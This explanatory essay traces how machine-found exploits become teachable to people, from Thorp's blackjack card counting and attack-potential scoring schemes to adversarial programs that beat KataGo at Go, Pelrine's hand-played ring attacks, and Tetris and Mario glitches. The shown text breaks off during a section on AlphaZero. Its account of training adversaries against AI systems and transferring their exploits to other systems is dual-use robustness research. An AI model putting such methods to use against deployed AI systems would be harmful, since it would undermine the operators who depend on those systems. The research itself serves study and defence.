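# When machine-discovered exploits become teachable to ordinary humans

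## What does it mean for a machine-found exploit to be teachable?

An exploit, meaning a way of beating a system, is teachable if a person can carry it out after an explanation, without the machine that found it. Computer programs now search for weaknesses in game-playing AI, chatbots and ordinary software, and they find some that people had missed for years. A few of those weaknesses are simple to use once explained. An early example came from blackjack in the 1960s and involved a computer, a bestselling book and a public fight over the rules.

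### A computer at the blackjack table

A blackjack player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over, and the dealer must follow fixed rules. Around 1960, casinos dealt several hands in a row from a single deck before shuffling. The mathematician Edward Thorp saw that this made blackjack different from roulette, because the cards already dealt change the odds on the cards still to come. In an interview broadcast by WFAE (2017), Thorp recalled that the idea took a minute or two, though the calculations took about a year.

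Four earlier researchers, using desk calculators, had already computed the best way to play each hand from a full deck, now called basic strategy. They put the player's average loss at 0.62% of each bet. Thorp (1961), in *A Favorable Strategy for Twenty-One*, repeated the calculation on an IBM 704 at MIT and got 0.21%. He also wrote the program to accept any set of remaining cards. A deck has about 34 million distinguishable subsets, too many to solve one by one, so he chose a few informative cases. The player's expectation fell to −2.72% with all the aces gone and rose to +3.29% with all the fives gone, the highest figure for removing any single value.

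The simplest version of the system relied on watching for the four fives, which anyone can do. The player bet the minimum while a five remained, then bet heavily and played from a special chart once all four had appeared. This happened on only 3.5% to 10% of deals. A second version tracked the proportion of ten-valued cards. It gave the player an advantage almost half the time, and an advantage above 4% on about a tenth of deals.

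Thorp had the idea and the IBM 704 worked out which cards mattered and by how much, so the machine found this exploit only in a limited sense. A player at the table would have had little chance of doing those calculations. Thorp published the results in his 1962 book, *Beat the Dealer*. Time's *Beating the Dealer*, from January 1963, said the book cost $4.95, including palm-sized, sweat-resistant charts, and described the computing behind it as equal to 10,000 man-years on a desk calculator.

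On 1 April 1964 the Nevada Resort Hotel Association announced that casinos would restrict splitting pairs and doubling the bet, two of the player's most useful options, and would reshuffle after a couple of deals. According to UC Irvine Libraries' *a winning hand*, an exhibition about Thorp, customers who had never counted a card disliked the changes as much as the counters did. People stopped playing, and the casinos brought the old rules back. They also tried dealing from four or six decks at once, which Thorp said was not much harder for players using a later, simpler count. Shuffling after every hand would have ended card counting, but it slowed the game and cut the casino's profit, so, as Time reported, casinos kept it as a last resort.

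### Did the casinos gain?

People in the business often claim that the book made casinos richer, because it drew in readers who then played the system badly. *Counters Culture* (Hiltzik, 1995) quotes Steve Forte, a former counter who became a casino consultant, calling the belief in a beatable game "the best thing that ever happened to the game." Blackjack had been a minor game thirty years earlier, but by 1995 it brought in nearly half of all table-game revenue, and almost $1 billion a year in Nevada alone. Bill Zender, then manager of the Aladdin casino, guessed that 80 of every 100 people who bought a blackjack book never learned even basic strategy. He thought counting took at least 200 hours of practice beyond basic strategy.

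Zender and Uyal (2025), in *The Costly Myths About Blackjack Card Counting*, give win and loss rates for players at different skill levels. Amateurs who have read a book lose 1% to 1.5% of what they bet, about a thousand semi-professionals lose 0.5%, and only some 150 to 200 professionals in North America win, at a rate of about 1%. These are consultants' estimates. The number of professionals comes from a conversation with two former counters, and the number of amateurs comes from an AI assistant. Carlin and Robinson (2023), in *Fear and loathing in Las Vegas*, provide firmer evidence that people play badly. They analysed more than 4,300 real hands and found costly mistakes, 80% of them from playing too conservatively, although basic strategy had been public since the 1950s.

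Bad play by readers isn't enough to prove that the casinos gained, though. A reader who would have gambled anyway and learns half the book loses less than before, which costs the casino money. The casinos could gain only if the book brought in new players or more play. By Hiltzik's figures, a skilled counter betting $125 a hand makes about $112 an hour. An amateur betting $10 a hand at the same speed loses $6 to $9 an hour at Zender and Uyal's rate. So roughly 12 to 19 new amateurs would offset each skilled counter at the tables. The book sold close to a million copies, so that seems easy to reach. Still, the case rests on insiders' testimony and on blackjack's growth, and neither separates the book's effect from everything else that was drawing people to Las Vegas at the time. Most readers probably did play badly, and it is likely, though unproven, that the casinos came out ahead.

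### The basic terms

Three terms from software security apply to the blackjack case. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a system that someone could use to make it do something its owner does not want. In blackjack, the vulnerability was dealing several hands from one deck. An *exploit* is a working way of using a vulnerability, such as counting the fives and betting accordingly. A *patch* is a change that removes a vulnerability. Shuffling after every hand would have been a patch. The six-deck shoe was an attempt at one, but it left the flaw in place.

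A *zero-day* is a vulnerability with no patch yet. An *n-day* is one that is already public or patched but still open on some systems. The flaw in blackjack went from a zero-day to an n-day when Thorp published. Crypto-Gram (2001), the newsletter of the security researcher Bruce Schneier, described how the danger generally rises when one person knows of a flaw and keeps rising as the news spreads.

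*Coordinated disclosure* means first telling whoever can fix a flaw, then publishing the details once it is patched or a deadline passes, though the length of that deadline is disputed. Thorp took a different course. According to UC Irvine Libraries, he wrote to twenty-six Nevada casinos, but he was asking what rules they used. He explained in *The Invention of the First Wearable Computer* (1998) that he had wanted to publish quickly because he feared plagiarism.

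A *threat model* describes who might attack a system, what they can do, what they want and what resources an attack would take. The last item needs to be split in two.

### Discovery cost and execution cost

*Discovery cost* is the skill, computing power and time needed to find an exploit the first time. *Execution cost* is the skill, tools and time needed to use a known exploit. For card counting, discovery took a mathematician, a mainframe and a year. Execution took $4.95 and, if Zender is right, 200 hours.

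Card counting also took money and nerve. Hiltzik reported that a professional needed at least $70,000 in reserve to survive losing streaks, and had to convince the staff that they were an ordinary gambler. Card counting can therefore be taught but is expensive and difficult to carry out, which partly explains why casinos survived a book that gave away the whole method.

A threat model that assumes finding an exploit and using it require the same skill can underestimate or overestimate the threat. A casino will underestimate the number of attackers if it assumes that only mathematicians will use what only a mathematician could find. Two days before the rule change, the Denver Post carried a remark that Thorp might be qualified at mathematics but was "sophomoric in gambling." The opposite mistake is to assume that everyone who owns the book can win. Cecil Simmons, the casino boss at the Desert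 Inn, made this mistake when he said "we're out of the blackjack business" in a phone call to a rival.

In software, the first mistake is more dangerous because a program can supply much of the skill its user lacks. *Strong Cryptography Can't Protect a Weak System* (Coffee, 1998) reports a talk in which Schneier argued that an exotic digital attack is difficult only for the first person to use it. Everyone afterwards can run the first attacker's script without understanding how it works.

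Smartcard evaluators score finding an attack separately from using it. The general method of the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation, does not make this distinction. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives separate points for "identification" and "exploitation". It assumes that a different person carries out the exploitation phase, following a step-by-step script written during identification. ENISA calls this a worst case, since rival criminal groups may not share what they find. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, still described this difference between the general and smartcard methods in May 2026.

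Even schemes that score the effort of working out an attack separately from the effort of repeating it then add the two scores together, and the total can mislead. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021), a method for rating login software, is an example. Suppose an expert (5 points) needs more than a month (5), some restricted documents (2) and specialised tools (1) to work out an attack, but a layman can then repeat it in under an hour with a free script, on almost any device, for 0 points. The total is 13, and the method counts anything from 12 to 25 as resistant to attackers of "Basic" potential. That total reflects the difficulty before the script is published, after which an attacker with no expertise can get in. ENISA partly corrects for this with attack techniques that evaluators reuse on new products. After an agreed date, inventing the technique no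 longer earns points.

### Object, recipe or strategy

How much easier an exploit becomes to carry out depends on what the finder hands over. This can be an object to copy or run, a recipe to follow, or a strategy to understand and adapt. Card counting eventually came in all three forms.

Thorp's best example of an object is a roulette computer the size of a cigarette pack, which he and Claude Shannon built in 1961. The wearer timed the ball and the wheel with switches under the big toes, and a musical tone in the ear indicated which part of the wheel to bet on. The expected gain was 44%. The wearer had to practice with the switches but didn't need to know any physics. However, the hair-thin wires broke so often that the pair never bet seriously. A casino could also have defeated the device by refusing bets once the ball was moving, and the wearer could have done nothing about it. Software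 objects include ready-made attack programs and blocks of text that users paste into a chatbot.

A legislature can also ban an object. Other people built and sold blackjack computers, for up to $3,000 each according to the news report *Blackjack Devices to Count Cards Barred by Nevada Assembly*. Nevada outlawed the devices in 1985, with penalties of up to ten years in prison, but counting cards in one's head stayed legal. *Nevada Supreme Court Orders Casino To Pay Card Counter* (Rose, 2000) explains that the law treats counters as players with enough skill to win, so Nevada casinos resort to ejecting them.

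The pocket chart is a recipe, so its user has to follow the steps accurately but doesn't need to know why they work. ENISA's "proficient" attacker has about this level of skill and can follow an existing procedure if someone has spelled out any adjustments in detail. When the target changes, a recipe can fail without any sign of it. In modern counting systems, a count of +6 with one deck left is a strong signal to bet more. With six decks left, the same +6 is worth only +1 because the extra cards dilute it. A player with a one-deck recipe would keep making large bets on a very small advantage. Dividing the count by the number of decks left fixes the problem, but someone who understands the game has to add that step.

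Targets can also differ from one another even if no one has changed them. Phones vary in model and operating system, so an attack that works on one may fail on the next. The FIDO Alliance added a "replicability" factor to account for this, which raises the exploitation score by up to 6 points when an attack works on very few devices.

Someone who has the strategy knows that the odds depend on the mix of cards left, and can work out a new recipe when the rules change. ENISA reserves the word "expert" for people who can innovate and adapt like this. The strategy is the hardest form to learn, but one person who has it can help many others. Stanford Wong, a player with a doctorate in finance, published a newsletter on casino rules. In December 1994 an Illinois riverboat casino decided to pay 2 to 1 on blackjacks every Tuesday, instead of the usual 3 to 2. Wong told his subscribers on the first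 of the month, and they only had to turn up and play. Flights to the town filled up, and the casino lost more than $300,000.

A player can't adapt to every countermeasure. A shuffle after every hand leaves nothing to count, however well the player understands the theory. An owner can also restrict the player without changing the game. New Jersey casinos may not exclude counters, but Rose described rules that let them limit a suspected counter to $100 a hand while everyone else at the table bets up to $1,000.

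### Weak at what?

A *weak attacker* is someone who could not have found the exploit and has little skill in the field concerned. Any claim that an attacker is weak has to name that field. ENISA rates expertise by domain, so a specialist in cryptography does not automatically count as one in reverse engineering. Thorp was a professional mathematician, but he lost $8.50 of his $10 the first time he played blackjack, even with the published basic strategy on a card in his palm. In Go, people have learned an exploit that a program found. A strong amateur is weaker than the best programs but still much better than nearly all other human players, so a strong amateur's win does not establish that a beginner could do the same.

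## What happened when people learned the exploit a program had found in Go?

Go is a board game for two players, who take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the world champion, Lee Sedol, by four games to one, and Lee called such programs an "entity that cannot be defeated." *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) quotes the remark and reports that in 2022 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat KataGo, a program even stronger than AlphaGo, using a method he had learned from another program.

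David Wu released KataGo in 2019. It is free to download, and many enthusiasts and professionals use it to practise and analyse games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a given position. A search then tries out sequences of moves and corrects the network's suggestions and estimates. Go programmers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With one visit, meaning no search, the strongest well-tested KataGo network of 2022 played like a weak professional. With about 128 visits or more, it was better than any human.

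### How a program found the exploit

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Researchers call such a program an adversarial policy, or an adversary for short. The adversary could feed any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but it could not see the numbers inside the network. During games it could only place stones or pass, like any player. The copy of KataGo it trained against never learned from the games.

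KataGo had learned by playing against itself, whereas the adversary learned by playing against KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started as a random network and would have learned little from losing almost every game to a strong opponent, so the team first trained it against weak, early versions of KataGo. They switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary was winning often enough, and finally increased the amount of search KataGo used.

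The first exploit to come out of this was a trick with passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass too early, at a moment when the strict scoring rules used for computer Go gave the adversary the win. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, for 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. The team blocked the trick with a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. (The rule also introduced a new flaw. In some positions passing is the best move, and KataGo now had to play a stone there and lose points.)

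Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against KataGo with the rule in place, and the second adversary found a much more serious weakness. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo without the rule at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

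Training this adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days (days of work on one V100 graphics chip), which is a lot of compute for a hobbyist but little for a company. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later gave a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, which would lower the share to about 10%. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with roughly half the compute of the final one, already won 94% of its games.

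The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays Go so badly that novices can beat it. Tony Wang, a co-author of the paper and a novice player, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also put it on KGS, an online Go server, where it played over 2,300 games against the public in a month and settled at a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. In all of these games, it predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo. This probably hurt its play, but the team doubted that a better model of human play would have changed much.

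### A ring of stones

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a loop of stones and then capturing it. It starts a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds the group with stones that eventually join into a loop. The adversary then slowly surrounds the loop from outside. For most of this time KataGo could save the loop with a simple move, one that Wang and colleagues think a person with a few months' experience might find, but it plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the loop.

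In a discussion on the forum LessWrong in early 2023, Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that the error came from how the program's network counts liberties. The network passes information between neighbouring points on the board, one step at a time, which Wu compared to a game of telephone. As the count passes from stone to stone through a group, it adds up correctly if the group branches like a tree. In a loop, the network can count the same liberties two or three times, so the group looks much safer than it is. As evidence, Wu pointed out that the error disappears when someone edits the position to break the loop, even if the group inside remains surrounded. Large loops that matter probably arise in fewer than one in a thousand normal games, so KataGo had almost no training on them.

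Wu was a little over 70% confident in this account, but later evidence contradicts part of it. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, which does not depend on passing information from neighbour to neighbour. It played at about the level of the best humans but had the same weakness, losing 78% of games to an adversary adapted to it. The network's design therefore can't be the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is training by self-play, in which a program only plays opponents with the same blind spots.

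Some Go players already knew that programs misjudged loops, but a program discovered how to exploit this weakness. Wang and colleagues did not know about the weakness when they started, and nobody seems to have known that an opponent could deliberately create such a loop in game after game. The team also wrote some simple attacks by hand, such as playing around the edge of the board or mirroring KataGo's moves, but these almost never beat KataGo once the passing rule was in place.

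### One strong amateur studies the games

Pelrine, a co-author of the paper, is an amateur in that he doesn't play for a living, but the team describes him as a Go expert. He worked out the adversary's strategy by studying its game records, then played without computer help. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, lists his 14 wins in 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on the server. In the game he lost, he captured the loop as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

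He also beat the same bot after giving it a nine-stone handicap, so it had nine stones on the board before he played his first. A top professional with that advantage would win practically every game against any opponent, human or machine. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, another superhuman program, at 100,000 visits.

The adversary did much worse than Pelrine against programs other than KataGo. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against a third program, ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero. The comparison is rough because Leela Zero had up to 40,000 visits per move against the adversary and only 4,096 against Pelrine, and six wins in nine games is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 30% to 93%. The adversary was also handicapped because it predicted KataGo's replies while playing a different program. Wu tried Leela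 Zero and ELF OpenGo on test positions, found that they misjudged loops just as badly, and expected that an adversary trained against either of them would win consistently.

Even so, the gap between Pelrine's results and the adversary's is too wide for chance, and it fits a difference in what each had learned. The adversary had learned habits fitted to one opponent, while Pelrine understood that Go programs overrate loops and could adjust his play to whichever program he faced. This matters for security because the adversary needed unlimited access to KataGo's network to train, whereas Pelrine needed no access to Leela Zero's. Someone can work out an exploit on a program that anyone can download and then use it on one whose owner keeps it private. Wang and colleagues list independent human wins over KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai, and FineArt, which belongs to Tencent and is not public.

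### From the paper to the forums

Go players argued about the research in public, at greatest length in a 2022 discussion on the Online Go Server (OGS) called *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*. It began with the first version of the paper, which contained only the passing trick, and most of the replies were scornful. Players pointed out that the trick depended on scoring rules that people don't normally use. One thought the researchers had beaten the ruleset rather than KataGo, and another reported finding the same trick against Leela Zero over a year earlier.

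A former moderator recalled that a couple of years earlier, a cheat on the site had found a way to make a bot pass too soon and had used it from several accounts. The moderator wrote to the bot's owner and got no answer for several days. By then a second person was using the exploit, so the moderator shut down all the related bots. The fix was fairly easy, and the bots were back within days. The moderator kept the technical details private even when telling the story.

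The revised paper, which included the ring attack, came up in the OGS discussion on 30 November 2022. People were already trying to copy the attacks, and a thread about their attempts had opened on KataGo's GitHub page on 27 November. An OGS member soon posted short instructions, with a few diagrams and a sentence about surrounding KataGo's loop from inside and outside. The instructions didn't explain how to get KataGo to form the loop. When another member asked, "Did you try it? Is it really that easy?", the first replied, "How to force Kata to create big circle-shaped group is another question."

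In the first attempt described there, a member got a KataGo bot to give up a large group without a fight, but lost the game anyway after paying too little attention to the rest of the board. Then someone else announced a win against a bot running only 50 playouts (a unit close to a visit). At that setting, KataGo is weak by its own standards but still a very strong opponent for most people. The announcement came before the news that Wu had begun retraining KataGo in mid-December, so the step from paper to amateur win probably took two or three weeks.

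The story reached a wider public in February 2023, when the Financial Times reported Pelrine's 14 wins and other outlets followed, including Engadget with *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. On 18 February players were discussing the result in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023), a thread on another Go forum, and one of them already knew that a patch was coming. Later, a member of the OGS discussion wrote that people seemed to be using the strategy on the Fox server, and another predicted that it would mess up the ratings. Someone on the Chinese video site Bilibili apparently repeated the nine-stone handicap win against several versions of KataGo. By 17 April Nick Sibicky, a popular Go teacher on YouTube, had made a video lesson on the exploit, according to *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023), a post on the community site MetaFilter.

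The exploit therefore went from a research paper to a public lesson in less than five months. The forum posts show that the idea spread quickly among people who already loved Go and had free copies of KataGo to practise on. We don't know what share of them could make it work, because nobody counted how many people tried or succeeded, and players are more likely to post their wins than their losses.

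### How did novices fare?

There is very little evidence that a novice can beat KataGo this way. Tony Wang, a novice, won his two games against the adversary, not KataGo. The KGS players who won also beat the adversary. Those wins required only ordinary Go at a modest level. To use the exploit, a player has to steer KataGo into building the loop, surround the loop without revealing the plan, and hold enough of the board elsewhere for the capture to decide the game.

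*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the LessWrong post Wu was commenting on, tells readers who want to beat the AI, "You personally probably can't." According to the MetaFilter post, anyone with a basic understanding of Go should be able to follow Sibicky's lesson. Both could easily be right, since following a lesson is much easier than winning the game afterwards. Sibicky is a strong amateur. One OGS member claimed to have beaten KataGo on a 9-by-9 board before the age of ten, but the adversary's ring attack never worked on boards smaller than 12 by 12.

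Tseng and colleagues point out that it is easy to teach a novice to avoid losing a loop, and that someone who understands one version of the attack can almost certainly handle them all. KataGo turned out to be much harder to teach.

### Retraining KataGo

Wang and colleagues gave their game records to Wu, who chose positions from them and spent several hours adding examples by hand. Some of these were near-identical pairs in which the loop had different numbers of liberties. From mid-December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's training games began from such positions. Wu wrote at the time that he didn't know whether such a tiny rate would have any effect.

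KataGo slowly got better at handling the exploit. Members of the OGS discussion tracked a test position in which the weight the network gave to the correct move rose from 2% to 7.8% over three successive versions. Wu also posted graphs showing that the network overcorrected for a while, treating safe loops as dead. By May 2023 the original adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games against KataGo without search, and none of 50 when KataGo had 32 visits.

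The researchers then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, about half the original compute, after which it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. It still used the ring attack, but with the ring in a different part of the board. The change lowered its win rate against the old, unprotected KataGo from 97% to 56%.

Tseng and colleagues then found two ways to beat KataGo's December 2023 network, which had received over three times as much of the special training. The "continuous" attack, a new version of the ring, won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The "gift" attack, which didn't involve rings, won 91% of games at 512 visits. It led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly where a rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing. Wu added positions from both attacks to the training in February 2024. The researchers trained another adversary, whose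 "big" attack made larger, oblong rings and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits.

Another, more systematic defence used nine rounds of training in which KataGo and an adversary took turns to improve. After each round, KataGo usually beat every adversary it had already met. A new adversary could still beat it, and the last one won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days, while the nine rounds of attack took 5,114. Protecting KataGo against a known attack therefore takes little compute, and a defender would spend most of its compute finding attacks to train on.

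Retraining therefore made the vulnerability harder to exploit but did not remove it. KataGo's developer, David Wu, kept adding positions to the training data, and the original attack stopped working, but researchers using a few hundred to a few thousand GPU-days kept finding new attacks. In the OGS discussion, Wu had hoped that the weaknesses might run out, since each one so far had fitted a clear concept that a network could learn. Tests up to May 2024 went against that hope, at least for rings, but they don't show how KataGo's later networks would do.

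### The same player against the retrained KataGo

Pelrine also tried the new attacks by hand, again studying the adversaries' games first and then playing without computer help. His results were much more mixed than in 2023, as the comparison below shows. The percentages are the adversaries' own win rates.

| Attack | Adversary | Pelrine by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Original ring | 97.3% at 4,096 visits | Won 14 of 15 against a KGS bot, and beat KataGo at 100,000 visits |
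| Gift | 91% at 512 visits | Won at 1 visit, and failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 |
| Continuous | 65% at 4,096 visits | Won at 512 visits after more than 20 attempts |
| Big | 56% at 65,536 visits | Won on the third attempt at 4,096 visits |
| Ring against the vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits | Won at 65,536 visits, the easiest of the later four |

An adversary's win rate did not reliably predict how well Pelrine would do with its attack. The gift attack had the highest win rate of the four later attacks, but he couldn't get it to work against KataGo with any serious search. It was easy to make KataGo blunder, but hard to keep the rest of the board balanced so that KataGo rated the gift worth playing but didn't search far enough ahead to detect the consequences. The big attack had the lowest win rate, though against the toughest setting, and making a ring bigger is a simple goal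 for a person.

Both the continuous and big attacks targeted the December 2023 network, but the big attack succeeded against eight times as much search. Practice probably explains part of this difference. Pelrine seems to have tried the big attack second, after more than 20 games against the same network, and he had been playing ring attacks for over a year. His single win with the continuous attack also needed his own idea of making the final threat against the ring look like a natural move with another purpose. The adversary did not seem to do this in its games.

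All five rows describe one expert, so they don't show how many attempts another strong amateur would need, let alone a weak one. They do suggest that retraining made the exploit harder for a human player to carry out. Pelrine had won almost every game against the strongest bot on KGS. Against the retrained KataGo, he needed several or many attempts, and he first had to study a new set of games that took hundreds of GPU-days to produce. The experiments did not test whether he could have adapted the original ring attack without those games.

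## What makes an exploit easy or hard for a person to carry out?

Pelrine found some of the Go attacks much harder to carry out than others, and the programs' win rates did not predict which. Six properties seem to matter more: how long the explanation is, how precise and well timed the moves must be, how much feedback a person gets during an attempt, how many mistakes the exploit tolerates, how serious the consequences of a failed try are, and whether the same explanation works on many targets.

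Video games provide the clearest cases, because players record their attempts and argue in public about who did what first. These cases can't prove that the list of properties is complete, because no two differ in only one property.

### A one-sentence instruction in Tetris

In Tetris, the player stacks falling blocks and clears lines by filling them. Nintendo's 1989 version has no ending, but it can crash, and many players count causing the crash as beating the game. The first chance comes at level 154, where, according to *After 34 Years, Someone Finally Beat Tetris* (2024), a MetaFilter post, the game can crash if the player moves up to the next level by clearing a single line.

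That explanation is one sentence long, and people knew about the crash for years before anyone could use it. In *Looking Beyond the NES Tetris Game Crash*, the Tetris player biggiemac42 traces the knowledge to a 2014 blog post whose author had studied the game's code. In 2021 the programmer Greg Cannon wrote StackRabbit, a program that plays Tetris. The MetaFilter post credits Cannon with discovering the crash, but if biggiemac42 is right, StackRabbit rediscovered it.

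StackRabbit reached level 237 before the game crashed, as Hamilton (2024) reports in *After almost 40 years, someone finally beat ‘Tetris’*. StackRabbit was playing on modified code, so its results did not apply directly to the original game. But the run showed that a crash could depend on very specific conditions, such as which piece was in play or how many lines the player cleared at once. Players then worked out which conditions would crash the original game and collected them in a large spreadsheet.

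The hard part was surviving until level 154. From level 29 the blocks fall so fast that holding down a button no longer moves them to the edge of the board in time. In 2011 a player reached level 30 by "hypertapping", or vibrating a finger to press the button about 12 times a second. Nine years later the record was still level 38. Then a player invented "rolling", which is drumming several fingers on the back of the controller to push it against a finger on the front. 404 Media's *13-Year-Old Becomes First Person to Ever Beat Tetris* puts rolling at 20 or more presses a second. By April 2022 the record was level 95.

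On 21 December 2023 Willis Gibson, aged 13, missed the crash at level 154 but triggered one at level 157, about 38 minutes into the game. This first crash by hand came more than nine years after the blog post and about two years after StackRabbit's. A second player crashed the game on 3 January 2024 and a third about a day later. Hand skill accounts for most of the delay, because hand speed takes a long time to build. Publicity may have encouraged the second and third players, but they couldn't have built that speed in two weeks. The spreadsheet showed players what to aim for, and Hamilton writes that it prompted Gibson's attempt.

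### A Mario glitch with better instructions

Speedrunners try to finish a game as fast as possible. Some of them make tool-assisted runs, in which they script every button press in advance, frame by frame. These runs often contain tricks that seem impossible for a person to perform live. The flagpole glitch in *Super Mario Bros.* (1985) was one of them. Mario ends most levels by grabbing a flagpole and waiting for the flag to come down. If he grabs the pole from inside the block it stands on, the game skips the wait.

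Motherboard, a technology site, explained in 2018 why players had given up on doing this by hand. The game stores Mario's position more precisely than the screen shows it, and the glitch works only from certain positions. In the first level, just running and jumping at the block puts Mario in a wrong position. Players therefore had to get his position exactly right without being able to see it, and a failed attempt gave them little clue to what had gone wrong.

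*Trying to find new ways to make flagpole glitch RTA viable*, a thread on a speedrunning forum, describes later attempts to perform the glitch in RTA runs, which a person plays live. In late 2015, a player called DoorTK did it in real time on an emulator, a program that imitates the console. Darbian, one of the best players in the world, tried DoorTK's method and failed, and most people stopped testing. The member who started the thread worked out another method in early 2016 and eventually got it to work on a real console.

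In September 2016 a player called Sockfolder wrote a program to search for an easier way to perform a *Super Mario Bros.* glitch. Mario's hidden position always has the same value when a level loads, so the same moves always bring him to the same place. The program could therefore search for moves that a person could perform and that ended in a good position. Players could then follow those moves without seeing the hidden position. Other players made tutorials, and Kotaku's *Why The Super Mario Bros. World Record Has Been Broken So Many Times Recently* (2016) describes the result. A couple of weeks after the discovery, a player called Kosmic used the glitch to set a world record of 4 minutes 57.194 seconds. Darbian beat it within days with 4:56.878.

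Darbian couldn't perform the trick in one form, but another form became part of his record run, even though neither the game nor the players' physical abilities had changed. How hard an exploit is to carry out therefore depends partly on how much effort someone has put into finding an easier version, and a program can do that work too. Players below the very top could also use the new version. One member of the forum thread reported performing the glitch when their best time for the whole game was 5:08, which is 11 seconds slower than the record but still far faster than a casual player could manage.

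Another trick in the same game had no easier version, and about four years passed before a person performed it. In 2018 the speedrunner HappyLee used software tools to demonstrate the "top clip", in which Mario passes through a row of blocks in level 4-2. Players assumed nobody would ever do it by hand, but a player called Tole did in August 2022. Kotaku expected it to be good only for bragging rights because players had found easier ways to save the same time. In March 2025, players found a crash in the Japanese sequel and within days had used it to jump to the end of the game. They relied on software tools, and GamesRadar+ judged the jump probably far too difficult for a human to do in real time.

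### Mistakes and failed tries

The flagpole glitch is still unreliable. Darbian told Motherboard that a top player on a good day might succeed about 30% of the time. This is tolerable because the glitch comes early in the game, so a player who fails and restarts has lost well under a minute. If tries are independent, a trick that succeeds with probability *p* takes 1/*p* tries on average, or about 3.3 tries at 30%. At half a minute a try, that is under two minutes. If the same trick came at the end of a 38-minute game of Tetris, one success would take more than two hours on average.

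Long sequences are much harder, because the chances of success at each step multiply. Darbian also estimated success rates of 10%, 40%, 85% and 40% for the other hard parts of a perfect Mario run. Together with the 30%, these mean that about one run in 250 reaches the last level on perfect pace. (If the 30% applies separately to each of the three flagpole glitches, it is about one in 2,700.) In another article, Motherboard quotes Darbian as saying that 3 to 9 runs made it past the second flagpole glitch on an average night. The last level is difficult too. In 2017, Kosmic lost about 20 runs at world-record pace in a single room there.

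Mistakes matter less if the person has time to recover from them. KataGo often left its ring of stones unprotected until one move before losing it, so Pelrine could still capture the ring after a slow or clumsy move. The late levels of Tetris leave much less room for mistakes. Players who avoid the crashes can in principle continue past level 255, where the counter wraps around and the game returns to level 0. They know exactly how to avoid them, because the crash spreadsheet works as well for that as for causing crashes. But biggiemac42 explains that at level 249 the player must handle most types of piece in an awkward way, and that each slip carries a more than 50% chance of a crash. The player must place 25 pieces to clear the ten lines needed to leave the level.

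A failed attempt can also have consequences beyond lost time. A speedrunner can fail thousands of times in private, but a card counter who makes a suspicious bet may not get to play another hand, and an attacker who sets off an alarm may lose access or give the owner a reason to fix the flaw.

### One explanation, many targets

Every copy of *Super Mario Bros.* loads the first level with Mario in the same hidden position, so a player who learns the flagpole glitch at home can use it on anyone's console. The glitch is teachable in large part because a single tutorial works for everyone.

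A fixed set of instructions can fail when the target differs slightly from the one it was written for. One Tetris enthusiast scripted the button presses for an entire game that avoided every crash and got past level 255 on an emulator. When someone played the same presses on a real console, the game crashed at level 160, because the emulator had not reproduced the crashes accurately. A person who understood the cause could have changed the plan, for example by clearing two lines at a dangerous moment instead of one. Learning the strategy rather than just the steps makes this kind of change possible, and researchers have tested whether chess players can learn a machine's strategy from examples.

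### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. The ideas were for playing well, not for exploiting an opponent's flaw, but the teaching problem is the same.

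The researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Such positions were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late. For each position, its search gave a preferred line of play and some worse ones. Inside the network, each board position becomes a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers represented an idea as another list, *v*, and looked for the simplest *v* that told the preferred line from the worse ones:

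minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … so that v·z(preferred) > v·z(worse) at every step.

Here v·z means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Minimising the sum pushes most entries of *v* to zero, leaving only the features that separate the lines. If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

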